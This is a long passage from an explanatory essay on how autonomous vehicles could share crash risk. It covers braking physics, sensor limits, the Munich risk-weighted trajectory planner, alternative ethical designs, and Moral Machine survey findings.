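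Swerving would not avoid the pedestrian either. A car accelerating sideways at 7 m/s² takes √(2 × 2 / 7) = 0.76 seconds to move 2 metres, roughly enough to clear a person. It travels 10.5 metres forward in that time and 2.8 metres during the latency, so it needs about 13 metres but has only 12. When it reaches the pedestrian, it has moved only 1.5 metres sideways and is still travelling at close to 50 km/h.

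Braking and steering together come closer. If the tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total, a car that uses 7 of it to swerve has √(8² − 7²) = 3.9 m/s² left for braking. It then needs about 12.2 metres to move 2 metres sideways, and reaches the pedestrian less than 10 centimetres short of that, at about 40 km/h. That shortfall is well within the error of the calculation, so the planner must choose between hitting the pedestrian at 24 km/h and trying a manoeuvre that may either miss them or hit them at 40. If it takes another 0.1 seconds to decide, the car can move only 1.3 metres sideways and the swerve is no longer worth considering.

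The example assumes a dry road and brakes that reach full force at once. *Autonomous emergency braking optimal coordination control strategy for commercial buses* describes a delay before the brakes take hold, during which the vehicle keeps its full speed. The example assumes that the swerving car reaches its full sideways acceleration immediately, needs no room to straighten out and has an empty lane beside it. Most of these assumptions make the car look more capable than it would be in practice. The example also has the pedestrian standing still. Someone who walks on at 1.4 m/s would cover about 1.5 metres before the braking car arrived, which might take them out of its path or into the path of a swerve.

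### What the car can know by then

Sensors can establish in a few tenths of a second where something is, roughly how fast it is moving and whether it is a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. But the lidar on He and Shi's vehicle scans ten times a second, so a pedestrian may be in view for almost 0.1 seconds before a scan detects them. Calculating speed from positions takes two scans. If the two positions are each wrong by 5 centimetres in opposite directions, the speed is wrong by 1 m/s, which is most of a normal walking speed. Radar measures speed directly, but only towards or away from the car, and a pedestrian crossing the road moves mostly sideways.

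Sensors provide much less information about who the person is. Height gives a clue to age, but a van may hide half the body, and some adults are small. Lidar and cameras can't reliably identify a person's occupation. The planner also can't predict the exact harm, because it depends on how frail the person is, which part of the body the car strikes and how the person falls. When a planner assigns a collision a harm of 0.4, it uses an average for that kind of road user at that speed.

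Uncertainty about people's ages affects any rule that depends on age. Suppose a rule counts harm to a child twice as heavily as harm to an adult. The car sees two people and estimates a 60% chance that one is a child and a 40% chance that the other is. The expected weights are 1.6 and 1.4, so the intended difference of 1 has shrunk to 0.2, and a small difference in impact speed would outweigh it. Under a stricter rule that the car must always protect the child, an estimate only slightly better than chance would decide who gets hit.

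Research systems can avoid the problem by starting from facts that a real car would have to discover. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a planner on real traffic recordings and give it the paths that pedestrians and cyclists later took, with random error added. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, describe each emergency to their software in 40 numbers, including how many pedestrians the car would meet in each direction. These are reasonable ways to test a decision method, but the results cannot show that a car would have the facts in time. A rule is more likely to work on the road if it uses only things the car can estimate quickly, such as the number of people in each path, whether they are inside a vehicle and how fast the car would hit them.

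### Where to put the ethical work

A designer who has settled on such a rule must still decide when the computer applies it. The quickest option is to do the moral thinking beforehand and store the result as a few weights. In the earlier example of the pedestrian and the cyclist, multiplying the cyclist's harm by 1.5 adds almost no latency. The weights might come from engineers, a regulator or, in one proposal, an average over many voters.

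Stored weights fail in cases that nobody foresaw. Goodall asks whether it matters if the bus that veers across the bridge is empty or carries three people, and whether they are children. A designer can add a term for each possibility, but vehicles will keep encountering freak accidents and new road layouts. A cost function also returns a number whether or not its terms fit the situation, so nothing warns the car's software that a term is missing. If no term covers a person trapped under the car, pulling over can be scored as the safest trajectory, as may have happened with the Cruise car in San Francisco.

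Alternatively, the planner can calculate the risk to each person for every trajectory in every planning cycle. This adapts to the scene, but it takes time. With 200 trajectories, 20 road users and 30 moments along each trajectory, the planner must compute 120,000 collision probabilities. At two microseconds each, one after another, that would take 0.24 seconds. Running the calculations in parallel shortens the delay but usually doesn't eliminate it. In the 12-metre example, an extra 50 ms raises the impact speed from 24 to 27 km/h.

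Li and Okhrin save time with a two-stage check. Their software first tests whether the car and another road user would overlap if both followed their average predicted paths. It calculates the probability of a collision only if they would, using the distance between them relative to the uncertainty about their positions. The first test may miss a pedestrian who would be safe if they kept walking but not if they stepped back. Li and Okhrin also use the resulting risk as a penalty during training, so some of the ethical work happens before the car is on the road.

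Reasoning in words about each option is slower still. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, found that the model's latency grew in proportion to the number of trajectories, because it wrote separate reasoning for each. Sharing one piece of reasoning among all of them, together with other software improvements, cut latency by up to 69% without meaningfully reducing the variety of trajectories. Sharing reasoning makes sense for ordinary driving, but less clearly for an ethical comparison, where the reasons for and against may differ from one trajectory to the next.

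A separate module can also make the ethical decision, taking over only when braking will not prevent a collision. Mbrice and colleagues propose one, trained on human feedback, that overrides the driving system and chooses between keeping course, swerving left and swerving right. It adds no latency to ordinary driving, but the car has to detect that a crash is unavoidable before the module can take over. In the 12-metre example the car needs 14.8 metres to stop, so if a pedestrian is about 14.8 metres away, a small error in the estimated distance or grip can lead to a wrong prediction of whether the car will stop in time.

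False triggering is the greater danger. Goodall describes a study of ordinary drivers in which some safe manoeuvres, such as approaching a stopped queue at speed and then turning sharply into an empty turning lane, looked like near-crashes in the sensor data. To tell them apart, the researchers had to check video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm. Because real emergencies are rare, even an accurate trigger could be wrong most of the times it fires. If a car met one unavoidable crash every 10 million miles and its module misfired once every million miles, ten out of eleven interventions would be mistakes, and each might swerve the car towards someone who had been in no danger. Mbrice and colleagues' module also leaves out braking as an option, so unless another part of the car kept the brakes on, the car would lose the reduction from 50 to 24 km/h that braking alone achieves in the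 example.

A planner could combine these arrangements by applying stored weights to coarse risk estimates in every cycle and braking as soon as a collision looked likely, while slower software continued comparing the alternatives. The comparison would not delay braking, but the gap would keep closing while it ran, and the car could lose its chance to steer. The fast part of the system therefore still needs a sensible default.

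### A reflex and a decision made in advance

The computer's speed keeps more manoeuvres available in an emergency, but it does not make anyone accountable. Some people argue that it does, because a human driver has only a reflex, while an AV is quick enough to make a real choice, which its makers can answer for because they made it in advance. But if accountability comes from having had time to think, it belongs to the people who spent months setting the weights, and it would be the same if the car were slow.

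When a decision is made in advance and explicitly, people can examine the reasons for it. An investigator can ask a company why it multiplied harm to a cyclist by 1.5, who approved the number and what alternatives they considered. These questions aren't useful for a driver's swerve, because it may not match what the driver would endorse on reflection, as with answers given under time pressure in experiments.

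The difference shrinks when the car has learned its behaviour. Its developers chose the training data and the rewards, but perhaps nobody chose how it would treat a pedestrian and a cyclist in this particular arrangement. An explanation that the car writes at the time can be fluent and still be a poor guide to why it acted as it did. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that rewarding a small version of the model only for the quality of its reasoning raised its reasoning grade from 3.1 to 4.5, but lowered a score for how well its driving matched that reasoning from 0.62 to 0.53. Rewarding consistency as well raised that score to 0.85.

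A car may also behave differently from how its designers intended. After Huang and colleagues trained LTF further on local driving data, its predictions improved in offline tests, but it drifted out of its lane on both test drives. Delays can also cause unintended behaviour. With He and Shi's average delay, a car in the 12-metre example would brake before the impact, but in the slowest 1% of cycles it would not. A company can be accountable for this, but more for its testing and its tolerance of slow cycles than for selecting a victim.

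Drivers also make decisions before a crash. Someone who passes a school at 50 km/h while looking at a phone may have no options left when a child runs into the road, but they chose to drive at that speed and to look at the phone. Unlike a driver, an autonomous vehicle company makes such choices for a whole fleet and can leave a record of them.

### Slowing down first

In the 12-metre example, even a car with no latency could not brake to a stop in time. It could swerve clear of the pedestrian only if the lane beside it was empty. A car travelling at 44 km/h with the original latency of 0.2 seconds would stop just in time. At 30 km/h, it could take 0.9 seconds to react and still stop in time, which is long enough for many human drivers.

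Slowing down also requires much less knowledge. The car needs no information about who will step out, how old they are or whether the neighbouring lane is clear. Slowing down lowers the risk to the pedestrian without moving it onto a cyclist, so the designer has fewer competing interests to weigh. This is why the decisive ethical choice often comes before an emergency, and why Li and Okhrin want AVs to anticipate ethical problems in everyday traffic instead of only reacting to rare crises. Slowing down has limits, since a car travelling at 30 km/h would still hit a pedestrian 5 metres ahead, at about 14 km/h.

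The signs that a car should slow down often last long enough for slow software to recognise them. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby before the Waymo hit the girl in Santa Monica, according to the federal regulator's account in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). A vision-language model that takes a second to respond is too slow to help once a child is in the road. But at 17 mph the car travels less than 8 metres in that second, so the model could recognise a crossing guard 50 metres away and slow the car well before it reaches the parked vehicles.

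Driving 100 metres at 44 km/h instead of 50 takes about one second longer, for every passenger on every trip. A car that slows beside every parked vehicle may also irritate the drivers behind it or cause a collision by surprising them. Designers still have to weigh that delay against the risk, but they can take months to decide.

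## Distributing risk by principles written in advance

A designer with months to decide can write down principles for sharing risk among road users and have the vehicle's planner apply them in every planning cycle. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp at the Technical University of Munich, describes the most developed planner of this kind. The planner uses the same procedure for ordinary traffic and emergencies, and treats a dilemma as an extreme case of managing risk.

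### From sampled trajectories to a choice

The Munich planner first generates many possible trajectories from the car's current position and speed. A neural network predicts the most likely path of every other road user and how uncertain that path is. From these predictions, the planner calculates the risk to every road user at each moment of each trajectory.

Next, the planner sorts the trajectories into four validity levels. The lowest level contains those the car physically cannot drive, and the second contains those that lead to a collision. The third contains trajectories without a planned collision that still exceed a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. The remaining trajectories are valid and form the highest level. The planner considers only the highest level that contains any trajectories, so it always has something to choose from, whereas hard constraints could rule out every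 trajectory.

The planner then applies a cost function to the trajectories at that level. If they are valid, the function adds up risk, discomfort and lost mobility, such as driving below the target speed. If no trajectory is valid, it includes only risk. The car follows the trajectory with the lowest total for one time step, and then the planner repeats the process.

Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), develops the planner further. It illustrates the risk limit with an AV behind a slow scooter on a rural road, with trucks approaching in the other lane. Without a limit, the AV overtakes because the penalty for driving slowly outweighs the added risk. A limit of 10⁻⁷ keeps it behind the scooter, although the planner has no rule about scooters or overtaking. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead,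 since with a horizon of one second instead of two, it could begin to overtake before it could assess the danger.

### Estimating harm

The harm model starts from how much a collision changes each party's speed. For road user A hit by road user B, this is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives their speed relative to each other, and the fraction gives A's share of the change. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The planner converts this change into harm between 0 and 1:

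H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Harm rises with Δv, slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near 1. The researchers estimated the constants from American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users. The term c_area accounts for which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

H is the probability of at least a serious injury, so a harm of 0.4 means a 40% chance of one. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp deliberately do not decide whether death is worse than a life-long disability, so two collisions with the same H count equally even if one is much more likely to kill. They also leave out age and sex, which some legal rules forbid designers to weigh.

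For each trajectory, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by its harm at every moment and takes the highest result as each person's risk. Adding the results together would count the same possible collision several times. But the maximum ignores how long the danger lasts, so passing close to a cyclist for a tenth of a second can score the same as driving close beside them for two seconds.

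### Four principles in one formula

The risk part of the cost function combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each w is a weight. For n road users with risks R and harms H, the terms are:

- total risk: J_B = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ
- equality: J_E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users
- worst-off: J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1
- responsibility: J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ, with each rᵢ at least 0 and below 1

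Suppose an AV is about to pass a cyclist on a road with a barrier on the far side. It can pass close to the cyclist or move towards the barrier. The invented figures below give the probability of a collision, the harm and the resulting risk.

| | Pass close to the cyclist | Move towards the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 2% × 0.8 = 0.016 | 0.5% × 0.8 = 0.004 |
| Occupant | 2% × 0.05 = 0.001 | 4% × 0.2 = 0.008 |
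| Average risk (J_B) | 0.0085 | 0.006 |
| Difference in risk (J_E) | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Greatest harm | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A selfish planner minimises only the occupant's risk, so it passes close to the cyclist, which puts that risk at 0.001 instead of 0.008. Minimising total risk favours the barrier, because the cyclist's risk falls by more than the occupant's rises. Equality also favours the barrier, and is meant to stop the planner from achieving a low total by placing a high risk on one person.

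The worst-off principle, also called maximin, minimises the greatest possible harm, however unlikely. In the example, it ranks the two trajectories equally because the car could hit the cyclist on either one, even though it is only a quarter as likely to do so near the barrier. If the barrier were replaced with something more dangerous, which the car had a 0.9% chance of hitting with a harm of 0.9, the occupant's risk would still be about 0.008. But the greatest possible harm on that side would rise to 0.9, so the principle would favour passing close to the cyclist.

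The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk to people who created the danger. If the cyclist has an r of 0.5 for riding through a red light, the planner counts half of the cyclist's risk in the average. The average falls to 0.0045 for the close pass and 0.005 for the barrier, so the close pass now has the lower total risk. The equality term still uses the full risks, so it still favours the barrier.

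To assign r, the planner calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules. If a collision could happen only outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it. Drivers also receive a small r because their vehicles add more danger to traffic, and a driver approaching from behind is responsible for a rear-end collision. The researchers hope this will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of AVs that they know will stop, but acknowledge that a planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

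The researchers write that the planner will never try to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but the formula in the preprint does not guarantee this. It divides total risk by the number of road users, n, but does not divide the responsibility term, J_R. With two road users and an r of 0.6, each unit of risk to the responsible person adds 0.5 through the first term and subtracts 0.6 through the second, so putting that person in more danger lowers the cost. Dividing J_R by n as well would fix the problem.

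### What the simulations found

The Munich researchers ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the AV's risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Among these, the risks to the AV were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to vulnerable road users were significantly lower under the ethical planner.

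The harm in simulated accidents gave weaker support for the ethical planner. Total harm to road users outside the AV was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, although the risks had differed. The researchers attribute this mismatch to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. Because the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the AV, only the AV could avoid a collision, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle. They weighted the other principles equally, but only as an example.

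Geisslinger repeated the test with weights from an online survey of 247 people, which gave 53.5% to total risk, 34.7% to the worst-off and 11.7% to equality. The thesis also tests each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all accidents across the 2,000 scenarios. The figures for other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the AV minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

| Planner | AV | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
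|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

In this test, the ethical planner more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users compared with the selfish one. Harm to the AV rose by 0.51 and harm to other vehicles by 1.07, so about two thirds of the added harm fell on people who had not chosen to ride in an AV. The thesis describes this as a shift of risk to the AV, which is not quite accurate. The outcome may still be preferable because those people were at least inside vehicles.

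The planner that minimised only total risk did nearly as well for vulnerable road users and slightly better overall, so most of the benefit came from counting everyone's risk at all. Using the worst-off principle alone was almost as bad as ignoring risk, probably because it leaves out how likely each harm is. All these differences come from only a few accidents. The drop of 1.91 in harm to vulnerable road users equals about two collisions with the greatest possible harm, and it could change a lot if a few accidents had turned out differently.

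Adding a maximum acceptable risk of 10⁻⁵ to the ethical planner cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a reduction almost ten times the difference between the ethical and selfish planners. Under a stricter limit of 10⁻⁶, total harm rose to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests this is because the simulated traffic does not react to the AV, so an AV that slows or stops can cause a crash. The best limit in this simulation may therefore be wrong for real streets. When the planner was published, the Technical University of Munich had tested it only in simulation and was planning road tests with its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

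### Ranking people or duties

A planner can avoid weights by putting road users or duties in strict order. Wang, Huang and colleagues proposed such a planner in 2020. Li and Okhrin describe a design that ranks road users and reduces their collision risks in that order. If the cyclist ranks above the occupant in the barrier example, the car moves towards the barrier because the cyclist's risk is lower there (0.004 rather than 0.016). It would make the same choice even if the occupant's risk there were 0.5.

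An engineer could soften this by treating small differences in the top-ranked person's risk as ties. Without such a threshold, the lower ranks would almost never matter, since two estimated risks are rarely exactly equal. But someone must choose the threshold, and it functions much like a weight.

In 2017, Thornton, Gerdes and colleagues published a controller that combines costs with duties, which can act as constraints. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) mentions another duty-based design, by Pickering and D'Souza, for highway driving. Such designs fit the common belief that some acts are wrong even if they reduce total harm. But when two duties conflict in an unavoidable crash, the designer must again decide which one to relax, and by how much.

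In the same year, the philosopher Derek Leben proposed an algorithm based on John Rawls' theory of justice. Rawls argued that people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society, would protect whoever ended up worst off. Leben's algorithm estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, compares the lowest chance under each, and chooses the manoeuvre where it is highest. Unlike the Munich worst-off term, it takes probability into account. If risk is used as a rough substitute for the chance of death, the algorithm would choose the barrier, where the worst-off person has a risk of 0.008 instead of 0.016.

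Leben's algorithm needs no weights between principles, but the number of people at risk has little effect on its choice. Suppose one manoeuvre exposes a single pedestrian to a risk of 0.016 and nobody else to any, while another exposes ten pedestrians to a risk of 0.015 each. The algorithm chooses the second, which has more than nine times the total risk, to make the worst-off person slightly safer. A defender could reply that each of the ten still faces a lower risk than the single pedestrian would have. People who are not convinced will want to count total risk as well, which brings back the problem of how to weigh it against Rawls' principle.

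### Later designs

*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving* also builds on the Munich planner. It still assigns risks to each road user, but improves the network that predicts their movements. Better predictions should help any planner of this kind, because an error in a predicted path affects every risk calculated from it.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the AV's perspective. They argue that it ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party and in how well each can predict the other. The first part is hard to reconcile with the harm model, which assigns very different harms to a pedestrian and a car's occupants. The second part is stronger, because an AV in another driver's blind spot may have planned its exact next move, which the driver doesn't know.

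Their own planner estimates how predictable the AV is to others. In one simulated merge, the AV accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two cars when the other drivers could predict its path well, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind the second car when they could not. This behaviour is sensible, and a planner that used only its own predictions would have no basis for it.

Li and Okhrin use the Munich terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off to train a driving agent, EthicAR, by reinforcement learning. The rewards encourage progress and smooth driving, while a separate limit caps the ethical cost the agent may accumulate. Because that cost is near zero most of the time, the training replays rare dangerous moments more often so the agent can learn from them.

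They trained the agent on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest cost limit, average risk to other road users was 0.071 for the ethical version, 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a standard agent trained without either cost. In one scenario with a congested oncoming lane, the ethical version stayed behind a cyclist, while the other agents tried to overtake with little room.

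The comparison with the standard agent exaggerates the effect of the principles, because that agent also used a different training method. When the researchers added the ethical cost to the standard agent's rewards as a penalty, risk to others fell to 0.158, and a selfish penalty did about as well, at 0.164. Comparing EthicAR's ethical and selfish versions is fairer, but they differ by only 0.028, much less than the standard deviation of about 0.07 in each version's results. A variant without the network's memory of past moments exposed others to more risk in ethical mode than in selfish mode, 0.213 against 0.158. Writing good principles into the training therefore does not guarantee that the agent will learn to follow them.

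Li and Okhrin also suggest that driving ethically protects the AV itself. The AV's own risk was lower in ethical mode with the strictest limit (0.029 against 0.041) but higher with the loosest (0.031 against 0.025). The claim is plausible, since anything that prevents a collision helps both parties, but these results don't establish it.

Another approach leaves the planner unchanged and supervises its decisions. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores an AV's behaviour from 0 to 1 from the perspectives of a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a cyclist who wants safety and comfort, and the AV's driver, who wants to arrive quickly. If any score falls below 0.7, the car looks for a new trajectory and can temporarily reduce the penalty for crossing into the other lane.

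In simulation, the unsupervised AV followed a slow cyclist for the whole 35-second trip. The supervised AV re-evaluated its plan after 11.5 seconds, when the driver's score fell below 0.7, then briefly crossed into the oncoming lane, passed the cyclist and finished in 18 seconds. The cyclist's score had also been falling, because the model assumes that cyclists dislike having a car close behind them. A human driver might well do the same. A different threshold would have changed when, or whether, the car left its lane. The researchers acknowledge that their trigger does not resolve conflicts between values.

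In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) score four ways an AV can deal with a similar cyclist: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. With equal weights for the policymaker, driver and cyclist, the small-gap overtake scores highest and staying behind lowest. Small changes in the weights can abruptly change which option scores highest. Giving more weight to the cyclist favours the large gap, and giving more to the policymaker favours staying behind.

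To discourage designers from ignoring anyone, the researchers multiply the scores by a balance factor, which is highest when the weights are equal and zero if anyone has no weight. But the factor is the same for all four trajectories, so it can't change which one wins under a given set of weights. It can only favour one set of weights over another, and it favours equal weights because the researchers chose them as the ideal.

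### Why principles do not set their own weights

The main objection to all these designs is that their principles specify what the planner should count but not how much each principle should matter compared with the others. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise the Munich planner on related grounds in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they argue that some of the principles are taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. According to Suryana and colleagues, they also fault the planner for not making clear how it selects principles and resolves conflicts between them.

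Equal weights can lead the planner to choose an outcome that makes one person worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a cyclist has a risk of 0.010 and the AV's occupant 0.002. The average is 0.006 and the difference 0.008, so with equal weights these two terms add up to 0.014. If the car raises the occupant's risk to 0.010 without helping the cyclist, the average rises to 0.010 but the difference falls to zero. The sum is then only 0.010, so the planner chooses this outcome.

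In the Munich formula, raising the risk of the person who faces the least reduces the weighted sum of the equality and total-risk terms whenever equality's weight is more than half that of total risk, regardless of the number of road users. The survey weights avoid this problem because equality's weight of 11.7 is well below half of total risk's 53.5, but the equal weights in the original test did not. The thesis results for equality alone fit this pattern. Compared with minimising total risk, equality alone raised harm to the AV from 9.32 to 14.74, while harm to everyone else fell only from 5.58 to 5.50.

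Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence either. The total-risk and equality terms both multiply harm by probability, so their values are usually tiny on the road, while the worst-off term leaves probability out. In the version of the barrier example with a harm of 0.9, the two trajectories differ by 0.0025 in average risk but by 0.1 in greatest harm, 40 times as much. Raising the greatest harm to the power γ changes the size of the worst-off term, so γ acts as another weight.

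This also makes it hard to transfer weights from a survey to a car. In one question of Geisslinger's survey, people compared collision probabilities of 20%, 70% and 80%, where the terms have similar sizes. In the simulations, the AV's average risk under the ethical planner was about 0.00003. A weight of 34.7% for the worst-off reflects how people balanced the principles in the survey, but it may produce a very different balance on the road.

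The weights can decide where an AV goes. In some scenarios, the positions chosen for the AV two seconds later differed by more than 10 metres depending on the principle used. A designer could answer that the exact weights rarely matter, and the thesis offers some support. The ethical planner and the planner that used only total risk produced similar results, and Geisslinger found the differences between planners hardly noticeable in any single scenario. But small differences can add up over a fleet, as they do with passing distances.

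Moral theory might also supply the weights, but impartiality alone does not settle how much each principle should count. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi agreed that the choice should be impartial but disagreed about what people would choose. Rawls believed that people behind the veil of ignorance would give priority to the worst-off. Harsanyi imagined a similar choice and concluded that people would maximise average welfare, because each would have an equal chance of being anyone. Applied to traffic, Rawls' argument favours protecting the person at greatest risk, while Harsanyi's favours minimising total risk.

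Training does not remove the problem. Li and Okhrin give their agent 25 points for reaching its destination. They subtract 10 points for hitting a vehicle, and 15 for either hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. These numbers alone do not determine the agent's behaviour, because there is a separate limit on ethical cost. Still, neither equality nor concern for the worst-off implies that hitting a pedestrian should carry the same penalty as driving off the road.

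Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp think a social consensus among all road users should set the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, and that different countries, cultures or even individuals may want to set them differently. The argument is partly about fairness, since a fleet's weights expose pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers to risks they did not choose, which gives them a claim to help set the weights. Engineers also have no special expertise in how to weigh equality against a lower total risk.

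Paulo and Kirchmair are more cautious in their 2025 book on moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*. They want policymakers to combine public opinion with moral theory, rather than leave morality to philosophers or simply adopt the majority's view. The book presents the disagreement as a dialogue in which Professor Principia thinks surveys trivialise the issues, and Professor Skeptico replies that people's preferences still have some value, even if they should not determine policy without reflection.

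Hölzer adds a third character, an engineer called Technico, who asks whether a car could carry out what the philosophers and the public recommend. Hölzer concludes that a car in a crash should brake by default instead of swerving to reduce the total harm. Braking by default avoids some of the hardest comparisons between people, but a rule for exceptions would still have to specify how much safer swerving must be, and for whom.

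## How people's judgements about crashes are measured

Public opinion has to be measured before it can help set a planner's weights. Researchers have asked people which cars they approve of, had them choose between victims on a screen, and had them drive a virtual car. The answers depend partly on the method, so two experiments on the same question can support quite different weights.

### Approving of a car and buying one

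For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of American residents. They paid participants 25 cents each and recruited them through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In a survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many people the sacrifice would save. In a second survey of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

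People answered differently when the question was about their own car. Another 259 participants imagined riding in the AV with somebody else, in some cases a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, but on a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In a further survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points when people judged its morality and 50 when they chose for other people's cars, but only 33 when they chose what to buy.

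Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all AVs minimised casualties, but each buyer has a reason to prefer a car that protects its passengers. Governments often solve such problems with regulation, but these participants did not want it. The last survey asked 393 people how likely they would be to buy an AV. The median answer was 59 without a rule requiring AVs to minimise casualties and 21 with one.

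The researchers therefore warn that such a rule could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. As a hypothetical example, suppose that AVs would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and that the rule would prevent another 5. If the rule delayed AVs by one year, it would need 200 years to prevent as many deaths as the delay had caused. The size of any real delay is very uncertain, because the participants were predicting whether they would buy a product that did not yet exist. Many people now hail AVs as robotaxis instead of buying them. A passenger choosing a ride may think less about the car's crash policy than a buyer would, although no survey described here tests this.

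### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers then helped to build the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what an AV with failed brakes should do. Each dilemma shows two pictures, one in which the car stays on course and kills one group, and one in which it swerves and kills another. Each group has one to five characters, who may include babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals and pets. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyses 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

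A session contains 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 include two each about gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The website also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This lets the researchers estimate the separate effect of nine factors. They measure each effect as a difference between two probabilities, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas:

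effect of age = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

The effect for age was 0.49. When a young group faces an old one, the visitor must spare exactly one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1. A difference of 0.49 between them therefore means that visitors spared the young group about 74.5% of the time and the old group about 25.5%.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare people crossing legally and people of higher social status. They had weaker preferences for sparing women and fit people, for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course. Almost 493,000 visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the preferences.

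Countries differed more, and the researchers found three clusters among the 130 with at least 100 respondents. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and respondents there had weaker preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status. Both preferences were stronger in the Southern cluster, which contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Respondents there also had unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

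The preference for sparing people of higher status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Living with inequality might affect people's moral judgements, or a country's attitudes to equality might shape both its economy and how its people answer. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists four countries' scores, taken from the project's website. Among 117 countries, the one with the weakest preference on each factor scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1.

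| Preference for sparing | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that no other ranked country had a weaker preference for saving more people, but Japanese visitors could still have had that preference. A designer who used these scores directly as weights would give no weight to the number of people hit when building a car for Japan.

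The Moral Machine also labels each character correctly and states with certainty who will die. An AV's sensors can't reliably identify a person's occupation, so its planner couldn't use even a very accurate measurement of the preference for sparing people of higher status. Awad and colleagues accept that these assumptions are technologically unrealistic, but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

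They also accept that visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries. A huge sample makes the random error tiny, but it does not correct the bias that arises if the website attracts unusual people. Researchers still use the data to train algorithms and as a standard for judging AI. For example, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far language models' choices are from those of the website's visitors.

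### Letting people treat victims equally

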